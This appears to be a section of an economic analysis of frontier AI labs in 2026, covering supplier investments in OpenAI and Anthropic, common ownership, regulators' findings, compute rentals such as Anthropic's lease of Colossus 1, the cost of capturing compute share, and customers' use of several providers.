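- Amazon's investment of up to $33 billion in Anthropic accompanies a commitment to spend at least $110 billion on its cloud services by April 2036.
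- When Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the lab added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*.

Each dollar a supplier invests in a lab's equity therefore comes with two to three dollars of purchases by the lab, spread over several years. On these figures, at least half of the money must come from the lab's customers or other investors, although critics call these deals circular. If that money stops coming, the supplier loses an important customer and its shares in the lab lose value at the same time.

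The terms also give the supplier influence over when a lab can spend. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching certain milestones in computing capacity. If Amazon finished its data centres late, Anthropic could receive both the chips and the next instalment late. Anthropic cannot cancel its $110 billion commitment unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract, and it must pay the difference if it uses less. It therefore cannot move that part of its budget to a supplier with better or cheaper chips.

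Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to compute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The partners can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and they sell models of their own. Cloud companies brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. PitchBook points out in its note on the listing that if Amazon or Google cut its commitment, Anthropic would suffer through both its revenue and its shareholder base.

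A lab could use a supplier's investment to pull far ahead if the supplier backed no other lab. By 2026, however, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed to supply both. *Cloud and chip companies that supply several labs* examines how these companies divide scarce capacity.

### Whether shared owners would soften the competition

Economists have studied shared ownership in other industries under the name common ownership. The theory starts from the fact that an investor in two competitors gains nothing when one takes profit from the other, if it owns the same fraction of each. It would prefer both to charge more. If managers follow their shareholders' wishes, the manager of lab 1 will try to maximize:

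lab 1's profit + λ × lab 2's profit

The weight λ (lambda) is 0 when the labs' owners are entirely separate and 1 when the labs behave as if they had merged. To calculate it, economists add up over all of lab 1's shareholders:

λ = sum of (votes in lab 1 × share of lab 2's profits) / sum of (votes in lab 1 × share of lab 1's profits)

In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied this idea to US airlines, whose largest shareholders included the same few asset managers. They compared ticket prices on individual routes as the overlap among the airlines' owners changed, and estimated that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Investors might have bought shares in several airlines because they expected fares to rise, so the economists also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival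 asset manager, Barclays Global Investors, which changed the overlap for reasons unrelated to any particular route. They still found an effect on fares.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result. The measure of overlap combines ownership with each airline's market share on a route, and they found that its link with prices came from the market shares, not from ownership. Market shares and fares influence each other, so a link between them is little evidence of shareholders' effect on fares.

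Other critics doubt the formula itself. Suppose one fund owns 10 per cent of each of two airlines, and thousands of small investors, none with shares in both, own the rest. The small investors add almost nothing to either sum, so λ is close to 1, as it would be if the fund ran both airlines as a single company. A 10 per cent shareholder seems unlikely to have that much control, especially if managers' pay depends on beating the other airline.

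The theory fits the frontier labs even less well. Amazon and Google own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes, so they add nothing to the numerator or denominator of the formula. Amazon has no board seat or board observer. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. By the end of the year, index funds may buy up to 30 per cent of the shares offered at the listing, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but that is only about 2 per cent of Anthropic.

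Amazon would also prefer Anthropic to win customers from OpenAI. For each dollar of profit that Anthropic takes from OpenAI, Amazon gains 14.7 cents through its Anthropic stake and loses about 2 cents through its OpenAI stake. The loss would be about 6 cents if Amazon invested the full $50 billion at the March valuation. Microsoft would prefer the opposite, because its stake in OpenAI is much larger than its stake in Anthropic. The biggest strategic owners therefore don't share an interest in which lab wins.

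The labs showed little sign of competing less aggressively in 2026. OpenAI raised its usage limits when Anthropic lowered its own, and later cut prices to win Anthropic's business customers. Investors with shares in several labs also funded them unequally in November.

Shared owners could matter more in a merger. Gregor Matvos and Michael Ostrovsky, in *Cross-Ownership, Returns, and Voting in Mergers* (2008), found that funds with shares in both the buyer and the target were more likely to vote for a deal that hurt the buyer, because they recovered some of the loss through the target. A fund with equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly care how a merger divided the value between them, and would gain if price cuts ended. At the end of 2025 the two labs together had about 2.9 million H100e, 1.9 times as much as Google DeepMind, while OpenAI alone had only about a tenth more than Google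 DeepMind. A merger could therefore do more to create a dominant lab than years of faster spending, but Anthropic's founders could vote against it and competition authorities would almost certainly investigate.

### What regulators have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used its power to demand internal documents from the companies, and its staff published a report in January 2025. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to share in the labs' revenue or equity and, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, some control and exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The partners also exchanged technical and financial information.

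FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to obtain compute and engineers, make it more expensive for the labs to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The staff did not conclude that any deal broke the law, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report. The staff wrote before Amazon invested in OpenAI and Microsoft invested in Anthropic, so they could not examine cloud companies with stakes in both of the main independent labs.

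Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered only whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could investigate. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not qualify, partly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. Each decision concerned one investor's power over one lab, and the same test would not cover a fund that owned 2 per cent of every lab.

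The American government came closest to breaking up overlapping ownership of AI labs in its case against Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 the Department of Justice proposed that Google be required to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would harm its ability to compete, and in March 2025 the department dropped the proposal and asked instead that Google be required to give notice of future investments. A forced sale could have deprived Anthropic of one of its largest sources of money when it had far less revenue than OpenAI, and so widened the spending gap between them. Google has since pledged Anthropic up to $40 billion.

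## Cloud and chip companies that supply several labs

Google has pledged to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend about three times as much with Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft in Anthropic's amended prospectus. All three companies also supply OpenAI. Premise 3 of the case for OpenBrain is that companies like these will sell the leading lab a rising share of the world's compute, so it matters whether they gain by favouring one lab.

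### Why the labs rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. A large data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, and the builder must find land, electricity, transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A lab that rents avoids much of that wait and leaves the owner to raise the money.

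Renting also has drawbacks, because the lab pays the landlord's profit margin and the landlord learns how much compute the lab needs. Anthropic has started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the chips separately. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the payments on its five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic expects the programme to supply a growing part of its compute and to save money in the long run. Dean had the leading lab start building its own data centres at about the same time, in late 2026.

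### From one landlord each to many

In Dean's account of 2024 the two labs had no landlord in common. By late 2026 at least four companies were supplying both labs.

| Supplier | To OpenAI | To Anthropic | Own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | a main supplier | at least $44.9 billion | yes |
| Amazon | about $138 billion in two contracts | at least $110 billion | yes |
| Google | a contract since 2025 | at least $121.3 billion | yes (DeepMind) |
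| CoreWeave | a main supplier | since April 2026 | no |

Oracle is OpenAI's other main supplier. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX and has a $50 billion building programme with Fluidstack. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it first invested in the lab. In January 2025 it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which let it match any other company's offer to supply OpenAI with new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI signed its first contract with Amazon days later and a much larger one in February 2026.

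In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement again. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a fifth of the revenue from the OpenAI models it hosts. According to Epoch AI, it has shared none of that revenue since April. OpenAI now gains more when customers buy from it directly, and Microsoft competes for those customers with the same models. By May, Amazon was also selling access to OpenAI's models.

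Anthropic was never so closely tied to one company, since it rented from both Amazon and Google. It added Microsoft in November 2025 and CoreWeave in April 2026. That April it also agreed to larger deals with Amazon and Google. The Amazon deal is for up to 5 GW, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026. The Google deal, made jointly with the chip designer Broadcom, is for 5 GW starting in 2027.

To use this many suppliers, Anthropic had to make its models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics chips from both Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says the software that assigns work among these chips took years of significant investment. A lab without such software would find it harder to leave a supplier that raised prices.

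### How Anthropic came to rent Colossus 1

Anthropic gets some of its compute from xAI, a rival lab that it had overtaken. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own model, Grok. In February, Musk accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1.

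The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 MW of capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic expected to be able to use it within a month, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Anthropic needed the chips for paying customers. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been rationing subscribers' use by counting it more heavily against their limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. With the new capacity, Anthropic ended this practice for individual subscribers and doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code. At the conference where Anthropic announced the deal, Amodei said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 and was on a path to 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own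 infrastructure*. In February he had described a more cautious plan.

SpaceX had several reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting it to its other data centres. Mixed chips slow training badly, because thousands of chips work in step and the slowest sets the pace. They matter much less in inference, where separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and The Decoder infers that Grok alone did not earn enough to justify the site. SpaceX was training the next version of Grok at its newer site, Colossus 2.

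Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The price also covers part of Colossus 2, so the cost per chip is uncertain, but it was probably high. At the $2.50 an hour that Dean assumed for an H100, $15 billion a year would rent about 685,000 H100e, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 1. Unless Anthropic received a large part of Colossus 2, it agreed to pay well above that rate, and Epoch AI suspects a large premium.

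Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged the deal several times between May and October. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity by December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. It spent about $19 billion on all its compute in the first nine months of 2026. One customer, which Bloomberg identifies as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. Anthropic says it spent $5 billion on short-term compute that quarter, so the two figures probably cover mostly the same payments.

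### What a weaker lab does as a supplier

At the end of 2025, xAI had the equivalent of about 620,000 H100s and Anthropic had about 1.19 million, or 1.9 times as many. Moving 300,000 from xAI to Anthropic would raise that ratio to about 4.7 if neither lab added any other compute. SpaceX rented out about half of its lab's compute without the government pressure described in AI 2027.

A trailing lab with few customers can often earn more by renting its compute to a better lab than from its own models. If several labs did this, the leader could grow far faster than new data centres alone would allow. Renting is a more plausible way for one lab to absorb the others' compute than anything in the scenario.

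Labs that rent compute from SpaceX also help pay for a competitor's next data centre. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out compute, and spent $16.4 billion on capital equipment. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX is aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, more than four times what it rented out at Colossus 1. SpaceX could later train its own models there or find more tenants.

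SpaceX also rents chips to the AI developer Reflection AI and to Google, which reportedly pays about $920 million a month, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. At the same time, Google was renting its own chips to another competitor.

Either side can end the agreement fairly soon. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". Those terms would have let SpaceX take its chips back by November 2026. Under the revised terms, neither company can give notice on the two agreements until early 2027, so they could end between April and June.

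According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts that circulated on X in November, Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026).

Anthropic would struggle to quickly replace the capacity it rents from SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that Anthropic will pay about $46 billion under longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, compared with $37 billion for a full year of SpaceX capacity. Another $213.8 billion of commitments depend on suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, or include a right to cancel, and only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. A leading lab that rents compute from rivals is most at risk of losing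 it when those rivals are catching up. If SpaceX decided that Grok needed the chips, Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute within months.

### What suppliers gain from several tenants

A cloud company with one large tenant depends on that tenant's survival, as Oracle's credit downgrade showed. It also has a weak bargaining position when the contract ends, because nobody else may want so many chips at once. With two large tenants, the company can offer one lab's unwanted capacity to the other and let them bid against each other. This helps most if a single lab fails, and much less if demand for AI falls and hurts every tenant.

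Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic. They also own shares in it, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A cloud company with its own models has another use for its chips if a customer leaves, so it can bargain harder over price.

Chip makers want many buyers for similar reasons. A lab that took half of Nvidia's output could demand discounts and would have enough money and volume to design its own chips. Nvidia disclosed in its latest annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI thinks is OpenAI, had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from cloud companies. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies supplied.

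Google has the strongest conflict of interest, because its DeepMind models compete with Anthropic's. Its April deal with Anthropic is for 5 GW. If that figure refers to computing equipment and the chips are only as efficient as Google's existing TPUs, the deal covers about 5 million H100 equivalents, as much as Google owned in total at the end of 2025. Google also rents compute to OpenAI and Meta.

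If Google refused to supply Anthropic, it would help DeepMind only if Anthropic could not find the chips elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX are all willing to sell, so Google would lose the rental income and Anthropic would lose some time. Google also owns about a seventh of Anthropic, so it recovers part of any business that DeepMind loses to Anthropic. A refusal would do much more damage if compute became so scarce that Anthropic had no other supplier, and that could change Google's decision.

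### Suppliers that back one lab

Some suppliers commit to a single lab, usually one site at a time. Amazon built its Indiana campus for Anthropic, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI. A lab with a long contract for a whole site keeps rivals out of it for years, even if the owner supplies those rivals from other sites.

However, a lab's exclusive cloud supplier may still use most of its chips for other purposes. Dean estimates that Microsoft owned 13 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, when its exclusive contract with OpenAI was about to end, and that OpenAI used 5 per cent. Even if all of OpenAI's compute had come from Microsoft, OpenAI would have used less than two-fifths of Microsoft's chips. The rest served Microsoft's other customers and its own products.

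A supplier that favoured its own lab could create a larger gap. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used a little under half of them. If Google had given DeepMind everything, DeepMind would have had about twice as much compute as OpenAI, without needing investors, customers or another supplier to agree. Google would have had to shut down its cloud business for AI customers and the systems that choose its advertisements. It might accept some of that disruption if it came to believe that a short lead would decide who reached AGI first. So far it has signed larger contracts with DeepMind's rivals.

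### Scarce chips, power and memory

The price of renting a graphics chip rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, which is unusual for ageing equipment. The price of a one-year contract for an H100 had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, as better chips became available. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the 2026 increase.

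Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) was growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold. The two estimates are hard to compare directly, but if both held for a full year, demand would grow roughly three times as much as supply, and either prices would rise or providers would have to ration use.

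Builders also lack electricity. *How AI is powered* (2026), from the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counted 177 GW of planned gas plants that would serve data centres directly, because developers no longer rely only on utilities. Patel expects the world to add about 30 GW of AI compute in 2026, so the planned plants would cover almost six years of growth at that rate. But these are only plans, and both large gas turbines and memory were scarce.

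Google's sales of TPUs to outsiders give the labs another source of chips. Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres and only rent out time on them. Anthropic now leases whole systems for five years from investors who buy them, and the draft prospectus that Parekh describes listed more than $160 billion for TPUs through Broadcom. TPUs compete with Nvidia's chips for advanced packaging and memory, so these sales do little to raise the world's chip output in the short run, but they make it harder for a lab to shut out its rivals by buying up Nvidia's chips.

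### What it would cost to capture 40 per cent

Suppose that the 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025 triple to 48 million in a year, as the world's stock did during 2025. A lab with OpenAI's 1.74 million wants a larger share of the new total. The number of chips it must add is:

chips to add = target share × 48 million − 1.74 million

Factories supply 32 million new H100e in the year. The cost in the fourth column uses AI 2027's price of $20,000 per H100e, which is close to what Dean thought Google and Microsoft paid in 2025.

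| Target share | Chips to add | Part of all new chips | Cost at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (no change) | 3.5 million | 11% | $70 billion |
| 20% | 7.9 million | 25% | $157 billion |
| 30% | 12.7 million | 40% | $253 billion |
| 40% | 17.5 million | 55% | $349 billion |

The lab's cloud providers would pay these sums first and recover them through rental fees. Spread over Dean's four-year chip life, the 20 per cent target costs about $39 billion a year and the 40 per cent target about $87 billion, before electricity, interest and profit. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026. At a fixed price, the 20 per cent target would therefore be expensive but possible for a lab with rich investors.

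If every other buyer had also planned to triple its chips, the lab would have to take 4.4 million H100e from them to reach 20 per cent, and 14 million to reach 40 per cent. Factories could not make that many extra chips within the year, so the lab would have to bid up the price until other buyers gave them up.

How far the price must rise depends on the other buyers' elasticity of demand. If it is 1, they spend the same amount whatever the price, so they buy fewer chips as it rises. The price then rises to about $23,600 for the 20 per cent target and $39,200 for the 40 per cent target, and the lab's equipment costs $186 billion and $685 billion respectively. If the elasticity is 0.5, meaning the other buyers are less willing to give up chips, the equipment costs about $219 billion and $1.3 trillion. The last figure is more than Goldman Sachs's estimate of global AI investment in 2026.

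These are illustrations, since nobody has measured the elasticity, and it would probably differ between buyers. A firm running a free Chinese model for a thin profit would soon drop out of the bidding. DeepMind and Anthropic might bid more as the leader pulled ahead, because they could lose their place at the frontier without the chips. A general shortage would also add to the bill. If chip prices rose 30 per cent, as rents did in early 2026, the two targets would cost $204 billion and $454 billion even if no rival raised its bid.

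Many new chips would never be available for a lab to buy or rent. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. If they bought a third of the new chips and kept them all, a lab would need 82 per cent of the remainder to reach a 40 per cent share. It would also be bidding late, because the labs book most of their capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. To get chips already promised to another customer, it would have to pay both the cloud provider and that customer.

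Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking about 30 per cent of new compute in 2026. If OpenAI got half of that, it would end the year with about 6.5 million H100e, or 14 per cent of the 48 million. To reach 20 per cent, it would need more than four-fifths of the two labs' combined new compute, from suppliers that have already signed contracts with Anthropic.

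## Customers who use several AI providers

A lab that wanted a fifth of the world's compute would have to outbid its rivals for chips year after year, and customers would have to provide most of the money. Premise 4 of the case for OpenBrain therefore holds only if customers spend far more with the leader than with any other lab, but many of them buy from two or three labs at once.

Economists call using several competing providers at once multi-homing, as when a law firm pays for both ChatGPT and Claude. If the firm cancels ChatGPT and keeps Claude, it has switched. Routing means choosing a model for each task, often with software, so that a hard coding problem goes to an expensive model and a translation to a cheap one. A firm can route among one lab's models without multi-homing, and it can multi-home without routing, for instance when its engineers subscribe to one lab's product and its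 sales team to another's.

Customers who use several providers send the leading lab only the tasks on which its model is better. If they could use only one provider, a lab with a slightly better model could win all their spending. Easy switching also lets a lab gain or lose a lead quickly.

### What developers buy

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used data from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to study OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models through one connection. He examined four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with fictional characters, and found that each used a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both coding apps, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. But each app has many users, and each user might have used only one model.

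Fradkin also tracked usage after labs released new models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew usage from the previous Claude and had no obvious effect on other labs' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became more popular than comparable models, none of which lost usage at the same time. Developers adopted new models within weeks, mostly without dropping a competitor's.

Customers also paid more for a model that scored lower on a coding benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 per cent, yet Claude sold more. Loyalty like this protects a leader for a while, but it also protects rivals whose models have fallen behind.

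Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of the marketplace at some point in 2025. Anthropic peaked at about 50 per cent early in the year, Google passed 40 per cent around the middle, and xAI took share from both in late August with a cheap coding model. The ten most popular models in December had about 60 per cent of use, and none had existed in February.

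Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of all inference. Its customers have chosen a service built for changing models, so they probably use several providers more often than most AI customers do.

The same team therefore examined firms' use of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and found much less mixing. In mid-2023 more than 75 per cent of firms used a single model in any given month, and two years later slightly more than 50 per cent did. But most firms using two or more models in June 2025 put over 90 per cent of their use on one. Demirer and his colleagues conclude that these firms were mostly experimenting. If that is right, counting the firms that pay two labs greatly exaggerates how evenly they split their spending.

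But the Azure figures count models, not labs, and nearly all the popular models on Azure then came from OpenAI. A firm that used two OpenAI models counts as multi-homing although it bought from one lab, which overstates multi-homing between labs. A firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud counts as using one model, which understates it. These data can't be used to tell which error is larger. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft, and Fradkin also works for Amazon. Both companies sell the labs' models.

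Sales on OpenRouter are far more concentrated within each type of work than across the marketplace as a whole. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Demirer and his colleagues found scores of 3,000 to 5,000 in programming, health and marketing and nearly 8,000 in translation, but a lower score for all work combined. Different labs can therefore dominate different kinds of task. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the HHI for the inference market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. Du's data also rely heavily on OpenRouter.

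### Firms that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic

Ramp issues corporate payment cards, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. VentureBeat (2026) put Ramp's sample at more than 50,000 American businesses in May. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 16 per cent of the sample paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, and that about 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

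Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that firms were adding Anthropic and keeping OpenAI. About 4 per cent of each lab's customers were cancelling every month, and he argued that OpenAI's rate would have been higher if its customers were leaving for Anthropic. Equal rates do not quite prove this, but firms switching from OpenAI could have made up at most about two-fifths of Anthropic's new customers in January. OpenAI was losing about 1.5 per cent of Ramp's businesses a month, while Anthropic must have signed up about 3.5 per cent of them in January to grow as it did.

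Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that by April, 52 per cent of the firms that used either lab used both. Combining this share with each lab's total gives the split in the table.

| Ramp's businesses that paid | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 16% | 23% |
| OpenAI but not Anthropic | 20% | 9% |
| Anthropic but not OpenAI | 4% | 12% |

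The group of firms paying only OpenAI halved in three months. Many of those firms probably added Anthropic, but the total share of firms paying OpenAI also fell by more than 3 percentage points, so some of them left. Ramp reported that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. About two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI, so some of that 43 per cent must have left a smaller vendor or kept paying their old one.

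Kharazian reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 44.8 per cent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both labs. That is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI.

If 4 per cent of a lab's customers cancelled every month, it would lose nearly two-fifths of them in a year. Business software companies usually hope for a much lower rate.

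Ramp's figures have weaknesses. Its customers are mostly American, and the index records which companies pay but not how much, as The Decoder points out. Ramp itself thinks it undercounts Google, because many firms get Gemini as part of an office package. Ramp also shares investors with the labs. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) lists Coatue, GIC, ICONIQ and Fidelity as Ramp backers that joined Anthropic's February round. Kharazian has nevertheless published a good deal that would be unwelcome to Anthropic's shareholders, including a series called *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

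The biggest problem for this question is that a few firms do most of the spending. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers pay the two labs. The other 99 per cent could all use several providers and hardly affect either lab's revenue. The large buyers are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, which have the staff to compare models and the most to save by doing so.

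Some large buyers also choose models for their own customers. Freedom Bunker cites a VentureBeat report that two coding tools, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate in 2025. Both tools let programmers pick between several labs' models, so a company that pays only Cursor may be using models from three labs.

### Surveys by investors with a stake

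Venture capital firms have run several of the surveys that journalists quote on the labs' market shares, and two of these firms own stakes in labs they ranked. Menlo Ventures, a large shareholder in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 and found Anthropic in first place. The respondents were building AI applications at large companies and startups (TechBriefly, 2025). Heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that OpenAI's share had been 50 per cent two years earlier and that the survey excluded end-user products such as ChatGPT.

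Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and found OpenAI well ahead, according to a16z and The Decoder. A third survey, by Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), had about 500 respondents. SaaStr reports the results, citing the Wall Street Journal.

| Survey | Date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
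| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Share of business use | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Firms using it in production | 78% | 44% | – |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Share of spending on models | 56% | – | – |
| ETR | March 2026 | Firms using it and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | 40% |

Menlo and a16z each found that the lab it had invested in was ahead. Their samples may explain this without any bias. Menlo asked people who build with AI models, among whom Claude was popular for coding, while a16z asked executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, many of which had started with OpenAI. Even so, the match between investments and results is a good reason to prefer the ETR figures for ranking the labs.

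The surveys are more useful as evidence of overlap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares in the a16z survey add up to 122 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of those companies used both in production. The three shares in the ETR survey add up to 144 per cent. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports as one of its main findings that companies often use Claude alongside OpenAI's models.

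The executives in the a16z survey expected 53 per cent of their 2026 spending on models to go to OpenAI, and 18 per cent each to Anthropic and Google. By the second quarter, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. Their firms may have spent as they predicted, but customers had evidently not committed to one lab a few months earlier.

### Consumers

OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). It has about 100 million paying customers, or roughly one in twelve users. The fraction is approximate because some of those customers are employees whose companies pay.

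People who use ChatGPT for free can also install Gemini or Claude for free, so overlap among free users takes little subscription revenue from any provider. The overlap does matter for advertising, which depends on attention, and for the number of people who might subscribe later.

Unlike most businesses, paying consumers have a financial reason to choose a single provider. Subscriptions usually charge a flat monthly fee, so adding a second can double the bill even if the customer uses each half as much. A business that pays by the token can split its work between two labs for about the same cost. OpenAI's lead among consumers may therefore last longer than a lead among software developers. Lately, though, most of OpenAI's growth has come from businesses.

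Defaults also matter more to consumers, who seldom run tests to compare assistants. Google can put Gemini into Android phones, its search engine and Gmail, and Meta can put Meta AI into WhatsApp and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have to persuade people to open a separate app. If several assistants can answer an ordinary question well enough, many people will use whichever one is built into their phone or messaging app. A lead in model quality like OpenBrain's would help least with consumers.

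### What could tie customers to one lab

Multi-homing could decline if leaving a lab became more expensive, and a leader has every reason to make it so.

An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations is more useful to them than a new one. Similarly, a firm that has spent months writing instructions and tests for one model will find it more useful than a new one. Text files are easy to copy, though, so to keep customers this way the lab would have to store the memory in a form they could not take with them. Search engines had another advantage, because each search helped improve the results for everyone else. According to *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, such strong feedback seems to be largely absent from generative AI.

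Agents could tie customers more closely to one provider. An employee who starts each job by hand can easily open a different program, but a firm that lets an AI system handle refunds must connect it to its payment records, give it permissions, and check how it behaves in unusual cases. Changing models means checking all of that again.

So far most business use seems to be of the second kind. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested this by comparing the weekly pattern of AI use with that of ordinary card spending, because agents that work without people should keep working at weekends. According to Freedom Bunker, Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments. The test would miss an agent that answers customers' questions, since customers also write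 mostly on weekdays. This kind of use may be growing without raising Sunday's share, as customer service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October.

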